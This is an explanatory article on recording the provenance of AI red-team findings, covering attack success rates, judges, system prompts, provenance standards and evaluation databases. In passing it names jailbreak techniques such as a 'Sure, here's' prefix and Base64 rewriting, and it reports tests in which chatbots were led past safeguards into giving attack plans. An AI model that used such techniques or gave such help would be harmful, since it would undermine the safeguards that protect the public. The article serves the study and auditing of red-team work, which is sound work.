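# Provenance records for AI red-team findings: how outsiders can reproduce, compare and audit them as models change

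## What is a red-team finding, and why does it need a record of its origin?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traces the name to US military simulations during the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Security professionals adopted the term for people who try to break into a building or network, and AI developers borrowed it from them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. But the field has no consensus on the practice's scope, structure or assessment criteria, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

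A red-team finding is a documented case, or a measured rate, of an AI system behaving in an undesired way under deliberate attack. Many kinds of behaviour count as undesired. When thousands of people attacked eight language models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, their tasks included making a model confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and making it give away a fake credit card number.

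Most of these attacks consist of text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, which its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. Two more layers usually surround the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words, normally out of the user's sight. Safety filters are separate programs that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these defences. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two simple kinds: telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", and rewriting the request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A tester who gets a harmful answer has got past every layer and often cannot tell which one failed.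 The finding therefore concerns the whole system under test, meaning the model, system prompt, filters, tools and settings that produced the answer.

A judge decides whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a rule (such as searching the response for certain phrases) or another language model. An attempt is one attack input sent to the system, together with the response. Many attempts are usually summarized as an attack success rate (ASR), a slightly misleading name because it gives the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If the goal is to get a guide to building a phishing website, a tester may ask once, or ask fifty times and count the goal as achieved if any answer complies. Chu and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests once each, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, and reported an ASR of 0.31. Chouldechova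 and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with a setting that makes the answers more varied, and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but an ASR means little without a stated number of attempts and a stated judge.

Model names need similar care. A snapshot is a fixed, named release of a model. An alias is a name that the developer can switch from one snapshot to another, so two people who used the same alias in March and June may have tested different models.

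### That it can happen, and how often it happens

Some findings show only that a failure is possible, which takes just one example. Chouldechova and colleagues call red teaming used this way an "existence proof". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, produced four such proofs in the spring of 2026, when it secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four supplied feasible attack plans, two using a vehicle bomb and two targeting the electrical grid. Each time, the safeguards reacted by refusing, removing material or suspending the account, but the testers got round them with common techniques. An existence proof also requires checking that the answers are as harmful as they look, so GAO consulted experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports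 that they included the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

GAO ran the experiment once per platform, so the result doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that representatives of one company reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and said a third drew benign answers, a third drew refusals and a third drew redirections towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the testers had still got the information they were after. Both statements can be true, since the company was describing something like a rate and GAO was showing that an attack could succeed at all. But the company's three categories account for all the prompts, and none of them covers harmful answers. Either the company was rounding or it counted as benign some answers that GAO counted as parts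 of an attack plan, and only someone with the transcripts can tell which.

A single existence proof can have large consequences. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for everybody. Fortune (2026) reported that research on a jailbreak had prompted the order, though a cybersecurity executive who had seen the research said it was not geared towards offensive use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government supplied only verbal evidence. The company reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and maintained that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any jailbreak. The dispute was mainly about what the jailbreak proved, rather than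 whether it had worked. To settle it, both sides would have needed the exact inputs, the responses and the results of running the same inputs on rival models.

A failed attack does not prove that a system is safe. After a workshop with academics, officials and companies, CSET wrote in 2025 that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, because its results hold only for the conditions of the test. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities instead of a few answers in special circumstances, but Anthropic added that somebody would probably find one eventually. The failed search is useful evidence that such a jailbreak is hard to find, but that is a weaker claim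 than saying the model is safe.

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks work. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with success rates of 98 to 100 per cent in every domain tested, and that a public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor still worked unaltered. The evidence behind a rate has to include the failed attempts as well as the successes. It also has to include the list of requests, because a poor list alone can make the rate misleading. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used, they found one asking for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the category of political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. The ASR above 0.80 that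 Chu and colleagues reported for two OpenAI models in that category is therefore weak evidence of danger.

### Twenty successes, then eight

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and one attack, a script that rewrites each request as a jailbreak. The tester tries the attack once on each request against version 1 of a chatbot, and the judge marks 20 successes. Three months later the tester repeats the test on version 2, and the judge marks 8. The attack success rate (ASR) has fallen from 20 to 8 per cent. Did the model improve?

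The developer may have trained version 2 to refuse more reliably, but several other changes could produce the same drop without any improvement in the model.

The operator may have added a line to the system prompt or put a stricter filter in front of the model. Either change makes the chatbot's users safer, but a business that rents the bare model and writes its own system prompt gains nothing, so the source of the improvement matters to it. Such changes happen without a change to the model's name. The government lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. An attack on Fable 5 that worked in early June and failed in July might have failed because of a new filter, with the model itself unchanged.

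Decoding settings govern how the system picks each next word. The best known is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 combinations of these settings on two Llama 2 models. With one attempt per request, the ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as a success if any of 49 attempts succeeded, the ASR climbed with temperature. More randomness made some requests that almost never worked succeed occasionally, and an occasional success is more likely to appear over many attempts. The tester in the example makes only one attempt per request, so a changed decoding setting is less likely to explain a changed result than it would be in a test that allowed fifty, at least if newer systems behave like Llama 2.

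The attack script may have changed as well. Scripts often use a second language model, the attacker, which does the rewriting by following written instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much those instructions matter. They adapted five sets of instructions from real exercises to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of precision, which made 45 versions. Holding the attacker, attack algorithm and judge fixed, they generated 100 attacks from each version and ran them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The ASR was higher when the instructions described the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Examples were associated with a higher ASR and explicit definitions of harm with a lower one. Feffer and colleagues call results without their instructions "uninterpretable".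 That seems about right for a rate, but it goes too far for an existence proof, which stands however the tester arrived at it. If someone edited the attacker's instructions between the two tests, the edits could explain the fall from 20 to 8.

The choice of judge also affects the measured result. If both versions gave 10 harmful answers out of 100, a judge that caught all ten but wrongly flagged ten of the 90 harmless answers would report 20. A judge that missed two of the ten and flagged no harmless answers would report 8. Using the same judge for both tests helps but doesn't remove the problem, because a judge can make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. The expected ASR is still 0.46 for the first system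 and 0.60 for the second, because the judge tends to miss real successes on the first and flag harmless answers on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of an older model, Claude 2.1, for harmful ones.

Finally, the score can change by chance. A system that samples its words can refuse a request once and comply the next time, so even an unchanged system would seldom score exactly 20 twice. However, a gap of 12 in 100 is larger than chance usually produces.

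Each of these explanations is easy to test with the right saved data, but nearly impossible to test without it. The text of both system prompts would show whether they differ. If the responses were saved, anyone could rescore both sets with the same judge, without querying either version again. A provenance record is structured data of this kind, showing what produced a finding, from what inputs, when and by whom. The tester has to make it at the time of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that faults in a comparison are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers logged their data in very fine detail, and they had to run their own experiments because the logs of earlier work were insufficient.

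### Who checks, and what they are checking

Broadly, reproducing a finding means getting it again, comparing it means setting it beside a result from another version or model, and auditing it means testing the claims based on it against the evidence. People who check findings use these words differently depending on their jobs.

| Who | Reproduce | Compare | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make a reported attack work in-house, so that engineers can fix the cause | Run the attack before and after the fix | Confirm that published safety claims match the test logs |
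| Outside evaluator | Get the same result on the same snapshot without the developer's help | See whether an old attack still works on the successor | Trace a developer's claim back to the transcripts |
| Regulator | Confirm that a failure is real before acting on it | Find out whether a promised safeguard changed anything | Check the tests against the law or the company's own policy |
| Customer | See whether the failure occurs in its own product, under its own system prompt | Choose between models, or decide on an upgrade | Check that the supplier tested the configuration it sells |
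| Researcher | Recover the reported rate from published data and code | Separate the effects of attack, model and judge | Look for attempts or whole runs that the authors left out |

The GAO test shows how much these jobs can differ. The agency shared its findings with the companies on request, so a developer may be able to reproduce the attack on its own product. The public report labels the platforms A to D and leaves out the prompts. GAO released it on 18 November 2026, about half a year after the tests, and all four companies say that they have improved their products since. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, plans one of her first hearings on AI risks. The senators will presumably want to know whether the improvements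 worked, and that comparison requires somebody who has GAO's prompts and knows which systems received them. Anthropic has already disputed GAO's comparison between the models. The objection has some merit, because GAO tested each platform on only one of the two scenarios.

An audit requires more than reproducing a finding. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition of an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that attach to an AI system, and adds that a strong audit is clear about the questions it left out, the thresholds it used and the limits of its sample. According to Krywko's September 2026 article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, nobody has yet settled what rigour requires for the most advanced models. An auditor might need red-team transcripts, among other things. But Maurice Chiodo,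 a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned in the same article that a million documents help an auditor no more than none at all, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A provenance record would not help auditors if they could not find their way around it.

Results can also depend on who the tester appears to be. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models identical tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. If a developer tries an outsider's attack from a staff account and it fails, the model may have responded more cautiously than it did to the outsider.

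## What has computational science learned about recording how a result was made?

Most attempts to repeat computational research fail, even though a program usually gives the same output when it gets the same data. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected 27,271 Jupyter notebooks from the code behind 3,467 biomedical articles. A Jupyter notebook keeps a program, its explanation and its output in one file, and scientists often recommend the format as an aid to reproducibility. They tried to automatically rerun the 15,817 notebooks that were written in Python and came with a list of the other software they needed. The listed software installed properly for 10,388 of these. Only 1,203 of those ran to the end, and 879, about one in 18 of the notebooks tried, gave the same results as the original.

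Most of the failures occurred because authors had left out the conditions their code needed to run, and had little to do with the science. In 6,588 notebooks, software was missing or would not load, even though Samuel and Mietchen had installed everything on the authors' lists. Another 1,249 could not open a file, typically because the author had not shared it or had given its location on their own computer. About three-quarters of the notebooks that ran gave identical results. Samuel and Mietchen had similar trouble themselves. When they repeated their 2021 study in 2023, they had to repair their own code, partly because other software it relied on had changed.

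Most studies still fail to reproduce when a patient person reruns them, even though that person can often guess a missing piece that would stop an automatic rerun. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) examined 100 packages of code and data from papers at ICSE, a software engineering conference. Forty ran in full and another 24 in part. Fourteen reproduced the published results, eight without any changes. A major obstacle was the lack of guidance on checking the output, so someone who got the code running might still not know whether the results were right.

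Studies that query a commercial language model are closer to red teaming and have the same problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that 13 of 18 articles that supplied code and data were unfit for a reproduction attempt, before querying a model. Because answers vary from run to run, the team planned to run each of the other five studies up to 30 times, or as many times as 500 dollars would buy.

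*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. Rescoring saved red-team responses fits the definition of reproducibility well. Rerunning the test is harder to classify because it uses the original inputs and code but collects new responses, which makes it partly a replication. The report allows for this kind of difficulty by asking researchers to share the output of any step that involves chance and that nobody could reproduce even in principle, which in a red-team test is the set of responses.

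A study can also give the same result in an exact rerun and still be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed one common cause, data leakage. It occurs when the data used to build or test a predictive model contain information the model would not have in real use, which usually makes the model look better than it is. One study they cite tried to predict high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that had identified leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals are a minimum and can't be turned into a rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered existing reviews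 instead of sampling papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined the prediction of civil wars in detail. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, an older statistical method. All four had leakage, and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Readers could not have found the errors without the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the analysis is also correct, because the usual definition accepts a result even when a bug produces the same wrong number each time. Their standard is a good one for an audit, but a record-keeper has to separate the two questions it combines. A machine can often check whether a rerun gives the same number, but judging whether the analysis is correct requires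 someone who understands the subject.

### Sixty calls with the wrong prompt

Disclosing the plan, the code and the results in full can still mislead readers if the code did not follow the plan. Mateusz Kozłowski, an independent researcher, discovered this problem in his own work while preparing it for publication. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) describes a test in which five families of AI model were to write reports on 30 chest X-ray studies under each of two prompts, A and B, for a total of 300 calls. The file names, progress messages and results table columns labelled the 60 calls to Claude as planned, but all 60 used a third prompt, C.

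The cause was a common programming mistake. One part of the program copied the default prompt, C, when it started. Another part later replaced the original with A or B, but the copy was still C. Any difference between "A" and "B" in Claude's results was therefore just variation between two runs of the same prompt. A red teamer comparing two attack scripts could make the same mistake and publish a difference that doesn't exist.

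Kozłowski found several more faults. Four X-rays had reached the models with black and white reversed. The program had logged two empty files as successes. Some statistical tests had dropped missing results and then matched the rest by their position in a list, so any result after the first gap could be compared with the wrong one. He could correct these tests because the underlying results survived, and the main test statistic went from 154.73 to 182.29. But he could not calculate the answers that Claude would have given to prompts A and B, so he withdrew all the claims about performance. The public archive still contained old model names and numbers that he had corrected in the manuscript.

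Kozłowski sorts a result into six states: intended, executed, observed, analysed, reported and released. Something can go wrong between any two of them, and evidence about one state is weak evidence about the next. A label in a file name is evidence of what the researcher intended. To establish what the program executed, one needs the text sent to the model, recorded after all the code that might alter it has run. He thinks that checking this text on a single call would have exposed the fault before the program generated the 60 outputs.

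The audit covers one small project, so it cannot show how common such faults are. The same person also designed the project, audited it and decided which claims to withdraw. The program had not saved the requests it sent, so Kozłowski had to infer from the code that prompt C ran, though the inference looks sound.

### Entities, activities and agents

Scientists have built formal models for recording this kind of history. The most widely used is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of any object with three classes:

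- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or an idea.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and acts on entities, for example by using, changing or producing them.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It may be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software.

Whether something counts as one entity or two depends on which of its aspects are treated as fixed. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge. The car in Boston and the car in Cambridge may be two different entities. Similarly, a chatbot before and after a change to its system prompt is best treated as two entities, even if its name stays the same. If a record has only one entry for both, nobody can tell which one a finding is about.

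Relations link the three classes, and their names are in the past tense because they describe what happened. If a tester runs an attack script, the run *used* the script, each response *wasGeneratedBy* the run, and the run *wasAssociatedWith* the tester. If the tester translates an English request, the translation *wasDerivedFrom* the original. A revision is a kind of derivation in which the new entity is a version of the old one that keeps much of its content, like the second edition of a judge's instructions. W3C calls this relation *wasRevisionOf*, but its notation represents it as a derivation with the type "Revision". These links form a graph that a person or a program can follow from a result back to its sources, or from a source forward to everything that came from it.

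Derivation needs the most care. A painter may mix a colour and then never put it on the canvas. The painting activity used the paint and generated the picture, but W3C points out that one would not normally call the picture a derivation of that paint. Derivation therefore requires a path of use and generation, but such a path is not enough to prove it. W3C does not define what would be enough, and leaves that judgement to whoever makes the record.

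PROV can also hold the plan that an agent followed. Computer scientists call the plan prospective provenance and the record of what actually ran retrospective provenance. According to *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023), prospective provenance lists the steps to perform and the data and software each one needs. Retrospective provenance gives the input values, the outputs, the tools that ran, how long they took and whether they succeeded. In Kozłowski's project, prompts A and B were in the prospective provenance and prompt C was in the retrospective provenance. Someone with a record of both could have found the mismatch by comparing two lines of text.

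PROV is general by design and has no built-in terms for a prompt or a temperature setting, so researchers have extended it for particular uses. ProvONE adds terms for scientific workflows, which are chains of programs where each takes the output of the one before. It represents both the planned workflow and its runs, including workflows nested inside others. PROV-ML adds terms for machine learning, especially for training and evaluating models.

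RO-Crate solves the separate problem of keeping the record together with the things it describes. An RO-Crate is a folder with a single metadata file that lists the contents and how they relate, in a form that both people and programs can read. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) set out a plan for crates that would hold a workflow, a particular run of it and the test results. Leo and colleagues carried this out with three profiles, or sets of rules for what a crate must contain. The simplest, Process Run Crate, covers programs run one after another by hand. Workflow Run Crate covers an automated workflow as a single unit, and Provenance Run Crate adds its individual steps.

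The simplest profile may suit red teaming best, at least for manual work. Leo and colleagues illustrate it with a user who extracts the first ten lines of a file with one command and sorts them with another. No script connects the two commands, but a reader can reconstruct their order because the output of the first is the input of the second. A red teamer who chats with a model in a browser and then pastes the responses into a separate judging program works in the same way.

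*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a red-team record needs, because it represents individual exchanges with a language model. It is designed for AI agents, programs in which a language model makes decisions and uses tools. In PROV, an agent is anything that bears responsibility, so an AI agent is only one kind. Each call to a model is an activity called AIModelInvocation, which uses a Prompt and an AIModel and generates a ResponseData entity. The AIModel includes details such as the name, provider and temperature. A small piece of software around the model captures all this during the call, so the programmer doesn't have to write it down.

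The team's test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. After each layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one, and an AI agent picks one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A bad choice at layer 2 can affect every layer above it. With the graph, an engineer can trace a strange decision back to the prompt and response behind it, then follow the links forward to see which layers it affected. The live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. They showed that the graph contains the answers to such questions, but not that it helps engineers catch more errors.

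A red-team attempt corresponds almost exactly to PROV-AGENT's AIModelInvocation class. If a second model writes the attacks and a third judges the responses, their calls fit the same class. But PROV-AGENT has no specific class for an attack goal or a judge's verdict. Both would have to go into its general class for domain data, where two organisations could easily store them differently. Evaluation schemas address that problem by fixing the names and formats of such fields.

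### The example as a graph

The tester with 100 harmful requests had 20 successful attacks against version 1 of a chatbot and 8 against version 2. Suppose the operator changed the system prompt between the two tests, and the tester updated the judge. Suppose also that an outside expert reviewed the successes against version 1 and confirmed that response 37 was a usable guide to building a phishing website. Each row below is one activity.

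| Activity | used | What it generated | wasAssociatedWith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack run 1 (March) | 100 requests, attack script, version 1, system prompt A, temperature 0.7 | Responses 1 | Tester |
| Scoring 1 | Responses 1, judge J1 | Verdicts 1, ASR of 20 per cent | Tester |
| Expert review | Verdicts 1, response 37 | Confirmed phishing guide | Outside expert |
| Attack run 2 (June) | The same 100 requests and script, version 2, system prompt B, temperature 0.7 | Responses 2 | Tester |
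| Scoring 2 | Responses 2, judge J2 | Verdicts 2, ASR of 8 per cent | Tester |
| Comparison | Both ASRs | Claim that the ASR fell by 12 points | Tester |

The graph also has links between entities. Judge J2 is a revision of J1, system prompt B is a revision of A, and version 2 is a revision of version 1. Each ASR is derived from its verdicts, and the claim from both ASRs. In W3C's notation, three of the links look like this:

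```
used(scoring1, judgeJ1)
wasGeneratedBy(asr20, scoring1)
wasDerivedFrom(judgeJ2, judgeJ1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

In September somebody shows that judge J1 often flags harmless answers as harmful. The search for findings that depend on J1 starts with every activity that used it, which is only Scoring 1. Scoring 1 generated Verdicts 1 and the ASR of 20 per cent, so both are in doubt. The next step is to find the activities that used either of these, which are the comparison and the expert review. The claim that the ASR fell by 12 points is therefore in doubt too, although half of the evidence for it came from a different judge.

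This search does not return the ASR of 8 per cent, because Scoring 2 used J2. But J2 is a revision of J1 and may have inherited the fault. The revision link gives the tester a reason to check J2 but can't show whether it has the fault.

The search also returned the confirmed phishing guide, which was a false alarm. The expert used J1's verdicts only to choose which responses to read, then judged response 37 independently, so the finding stands even if J1's verdicts are worthless. If the tester recorded that the confirmed guide was derived from response 37 and not from Verdicts 1, a search that follows only derivation links will correctly leave it out. But such a search will also miss any finding whose derivation link the tester forgot to record. It seems safer to start with the use and generation links, which a program can record automatically, and then have a person remove the false alarms.

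Comparing the *used* entries for March and June shows what changed between the two runs. The requests, script and temperature are the same, but the version, the system prompt and the judge in the scoring step differ. Those three differences and chance are the possible causes of the drop, and the graph does not show how much each contributed.

The record does show which experiments would separate the possible causes. Rescoring both sets of responses with one sound judge removes the difference between J1 and J2. To separate the effect of the model from that of the system prompt, the tester can send the requests to version 2 with system prompt A. If the ASR goes back up, the new system prompt probably caused much of the drop.

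The comparison can show only differences that the tester recorded. If the operator also installed a safety filter in May without telling anyone, neither list mentions it, and the two runs look more alike than they were. An entry such as "filters: unknown" in both lists would help, because readers could easily take a blank to mean "no filters" or "no change".

### How much to record

A provenance format can require so much detail that few people adopt it. CWLProv, an earlier format for scientific workflows, captured every task and the data passed between tasks. Leo and colleagues report that this made it hard to implement, and suspect that the difficulty was one of the main reasons few adopted it. Only one program supported it when they wrote. They kept the mandatory fields in their own profiles to a minimum, and six workflow systems implemented them. This is some evidence for starting with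 few mandatory fields, though the two formats also differ in other ways.

The machine time that recording uses is a smaller worry for red teaming than for the supercomputer work where many of these tools began. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that holds records in memory and sends them in batches, so that recording interferes less with the main calculation. Most red-team attempts are just text. If each took up ten kilobytes, the 22,500 attacks that Feffer and colleagues ran would fill only about 225 megabytes. Tests of AI agents that work for hours with many tools would need far more.

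Human effort is the scarcer resource. In 2019 the National Academies noted that tools existed for recording the decisions made during a study but that most scientists did not use them. Red teamers probably won't use a system that makes them fill in forms between attacks either, which is a good reason to capture records automatically when the model is called. Automatic capture would also have caught Kozłowski's error if the software had saved the outgoing request rather than the label.

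*ReproBridge* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure directly whether recording how a result was made is worth the effort. Four coding agents (AI programs that write and run code) tried to reproduce machine-learning experiments, both from the materials that the original authors had released and from improved materials. The improved materials preserved what an earlier reproduction attempt had worked out, such as an installation procedure or a correction and the reason for it. They raised the success rate by between 5.5 and 23.2 percentage points, depending on the agent, and cut spending on the agents' model calls by between 16.8 and 23.7 per cent. These results support keeping working instructions, but they are weaker evidence for keeping a graph of links, which is mainly useful for tracing errors and comparing runs.

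The right level of detail depends on the questions people will ask later. Leo and colleagues describe three levels for recording a run: as a single activity, as separate steps, or as steps divided further into the processes that carried them out. At the coarsest level, the March test would be one activity that used the requests, the script, the chatbot and J1, and generated everything else. A search for everything that depended on J1 would then flag the saved responses along with the verdicts, even though the responses are sound and are needed for rescoring. Splitting the test into an attack step and a scoring step fixes this with little extra work. Recording which processor handled each call would add bulk and rarely help.

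Large records are also difficult to search. Souza and colleagues found provenance data hard to analyse at scale, and they used language models to turn plain-English questions into formal database queries. This avoids putting the whole database into the model's input, where it would not fit. An auditor can also inspect the query before trusting the answer, which is useful because the model might well misinterpret "depends on".

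A detailed record does not make an experiment valid. A PROV graph could correctly link every response to the list of 160 supposedly harmful requests, even though one of those requests was for tips on dating apps. As Kozłowski writes, "A reproducible pipeline may still implement an invalid experiment." Errors of this sort are common even in work that other people manage to rerun. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large reproduction of papers in economics and political science, in which 25 per cent of the papers had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing software.

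Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions, on which researchers must argue in writing that their model has no leakage. They admit that researchers can give false answers, and that outsiders can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis. A red-team version might ask the tester to explain why each of the 100 requests is harmful and which rule a model would break by complying. A reader could then dispute the entry for dating apps without running anything.

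## What must the record of one finding contain?

The fields of a red-team record fall into seven groups, each used to answer a question that people are likely to ask after the system has changed. A record needs fewer fields to show that a behavior can occur than to show how often it occurs.

| Group | Question | What to record | For an existence proof | For a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | What produced the answer? | Model snapshot, provider, system prompt, filters, tools, decoding settings | Needed | Needed |
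| Attack | What could the attacker do, and how hard did they try? | Threat model, script and its version, attempts per goal, stopping rule, rule for selecting goals and results | Threat model needed, the rest useful | All needed |
| Inputs and outputs | What exactly went in and came out? | Final text of each input; each response, including refusals, blanks and errors | The successful attempt in full | Every attempt |
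| Judge | Why does this count as a success? | Judge's version, instructions, threshold and measured error | The reviewer's reasons | All needed |
| People and dates | Who did this, and when? | Tester, reviewer, their ties to the developer, dates of attack and scoring | Needed | Needed |
| Severity | How much harm could it do? | Rating, scale, who gave the rating and why | Needed | Useful, for each type of harm |
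| Status and links | What has happened since? | Open, fixed, disputed or withdrawn; retests and corrections | Needed | Needed |

A threat model describes the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. Someone who types into a chat window poses a different problem from someone who pays for direct access to the model and writes the system prompt, so how much a jailbreak matters may depend heavily on the threat model.

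An existence proof doesn't need most of the attack fields, since it holds however many times the tester failed first. The number of failures is still worth recording, because the developer will want to know how much effort the attack took.

These fields are essential when the finding is a rate. A tester who tries ten scripts and reports only the best one will tend to overstate how well it works, because the best result is often partly luck. The stopping rule matters too. If two testers allow up to fifty attempts per goal and only one of them stops at the first success, they should roughly agree on how many goals the attack achieved, but not on the share of responses that were harmful.

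### What ran, and what counted as a success

The names of a system's parts may not identify what ran. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own defence against prompt injection (instructions for an AI system hidden in text that it reads). They checked each of the saved decisions on 5,000 inputs and found several errors in their published description. The full pipeline contained a different rule module from the one they had tested separately. The threshold for blocking an input had caused blocks only among the first 48 requests. In the version without a language model as reviewer, every later block came from a component meant to check another program's output, but it had been checking a copy of the input. A red teamer should therefore record which component refused or blocked each request,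 wherever the system reveals it.

The same audit shows how much a scoring rule can change a result. CASCADE can allow an input, block it or refer it to a person. The pipeline without the reviewer wrongly flagged 11.70 per cent of harmless inputs if referrals count as flags, but 1.51 per cent if only blocks count. The same problem arises whenever a red-team judge can answer "unsure". If a judge marks 20 successes and 10 unsure cases out of 100, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20 per cent if unsure cases count as failures, 22 per cent if the tester drops them and 30 per cent if they count as successes.

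The record should also state how often the judge is wrong. Microsoft (2026) tests the judges in PyRIT, its red-teaming tool, on responses that people have labelled, and files the results under a hash, a short string computed from the judge's configuration. Changing the judge's instructions changes the hash, so nobody applies the old error figures to the new judge by accident. Microsoft points out that accuracy alone can mislead when one kind of response is rare. On a set with eight harmful answers in 100, a judge that called everything harmless would be 92 per cent accurate.

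garak, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs ready-made attacks, comes with error figures for some of its judges, which it calls detectors. But garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that some detectors have no such figures, and according to garak's *Reporting*, the program then assumes a perfect detector when it calculates the uncertainty of a score. A blank in the error field could easily lead a reader to make the same assumption, so "not measured" is a better entry.

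### Every Eval Ever

The closest thing to a common record for AI tests is Every Eval Ever, a file format with a public database, released in June 2026. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) gathered results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found them in 31 formats. Some scores conflicted. LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a well-known exam for language models. The testers had used different harnesses, the programs that put the questions to a model and score its answers.

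Each record describes one run and has up to five blocks:

| Block | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Source metadata | Who reported the result, whether it came from a run or from a paper or leaderboard, and how the evaluator is related to the model's developer |
| Model information | The developer and model name, and the hosted service or local software that ran the model |
| General configuration | Temperature, length limits and other settings |
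| Evaluation results | Each score with its type, range and uncertainty, and whether lower is better |
| Instance-level data (optional) | The input, response and score for every test item |

The instance-level data are in a separate file with one test item per line. The main record gives that file's line count and a checksum (a value computed from the file's contents), so a reader can tell if lines are missing.

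Batzner and colleagues give each run a random identifier rather than identifying it by a fixed set of parameters, because two runs with the same model, benchmark and temperature may still differ in something that nobody thought to list. Repeated or conflicting results stay in the database side by side, so anyone who analyses the data has to find the duplicates. That extra work seems worthwhile for red-team findings, since a hidden filter can change between two runs whose recorded settings are identical.

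Accepted records cannot be edited. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and a short reason, so that people can check earlier analyses that relied on it. If two parties disagree about a result, the maintainers can mark it as disputed, but they do not decide which of two sound runs is right. Nobody had disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues wrote, so the procedure was untested in practice.

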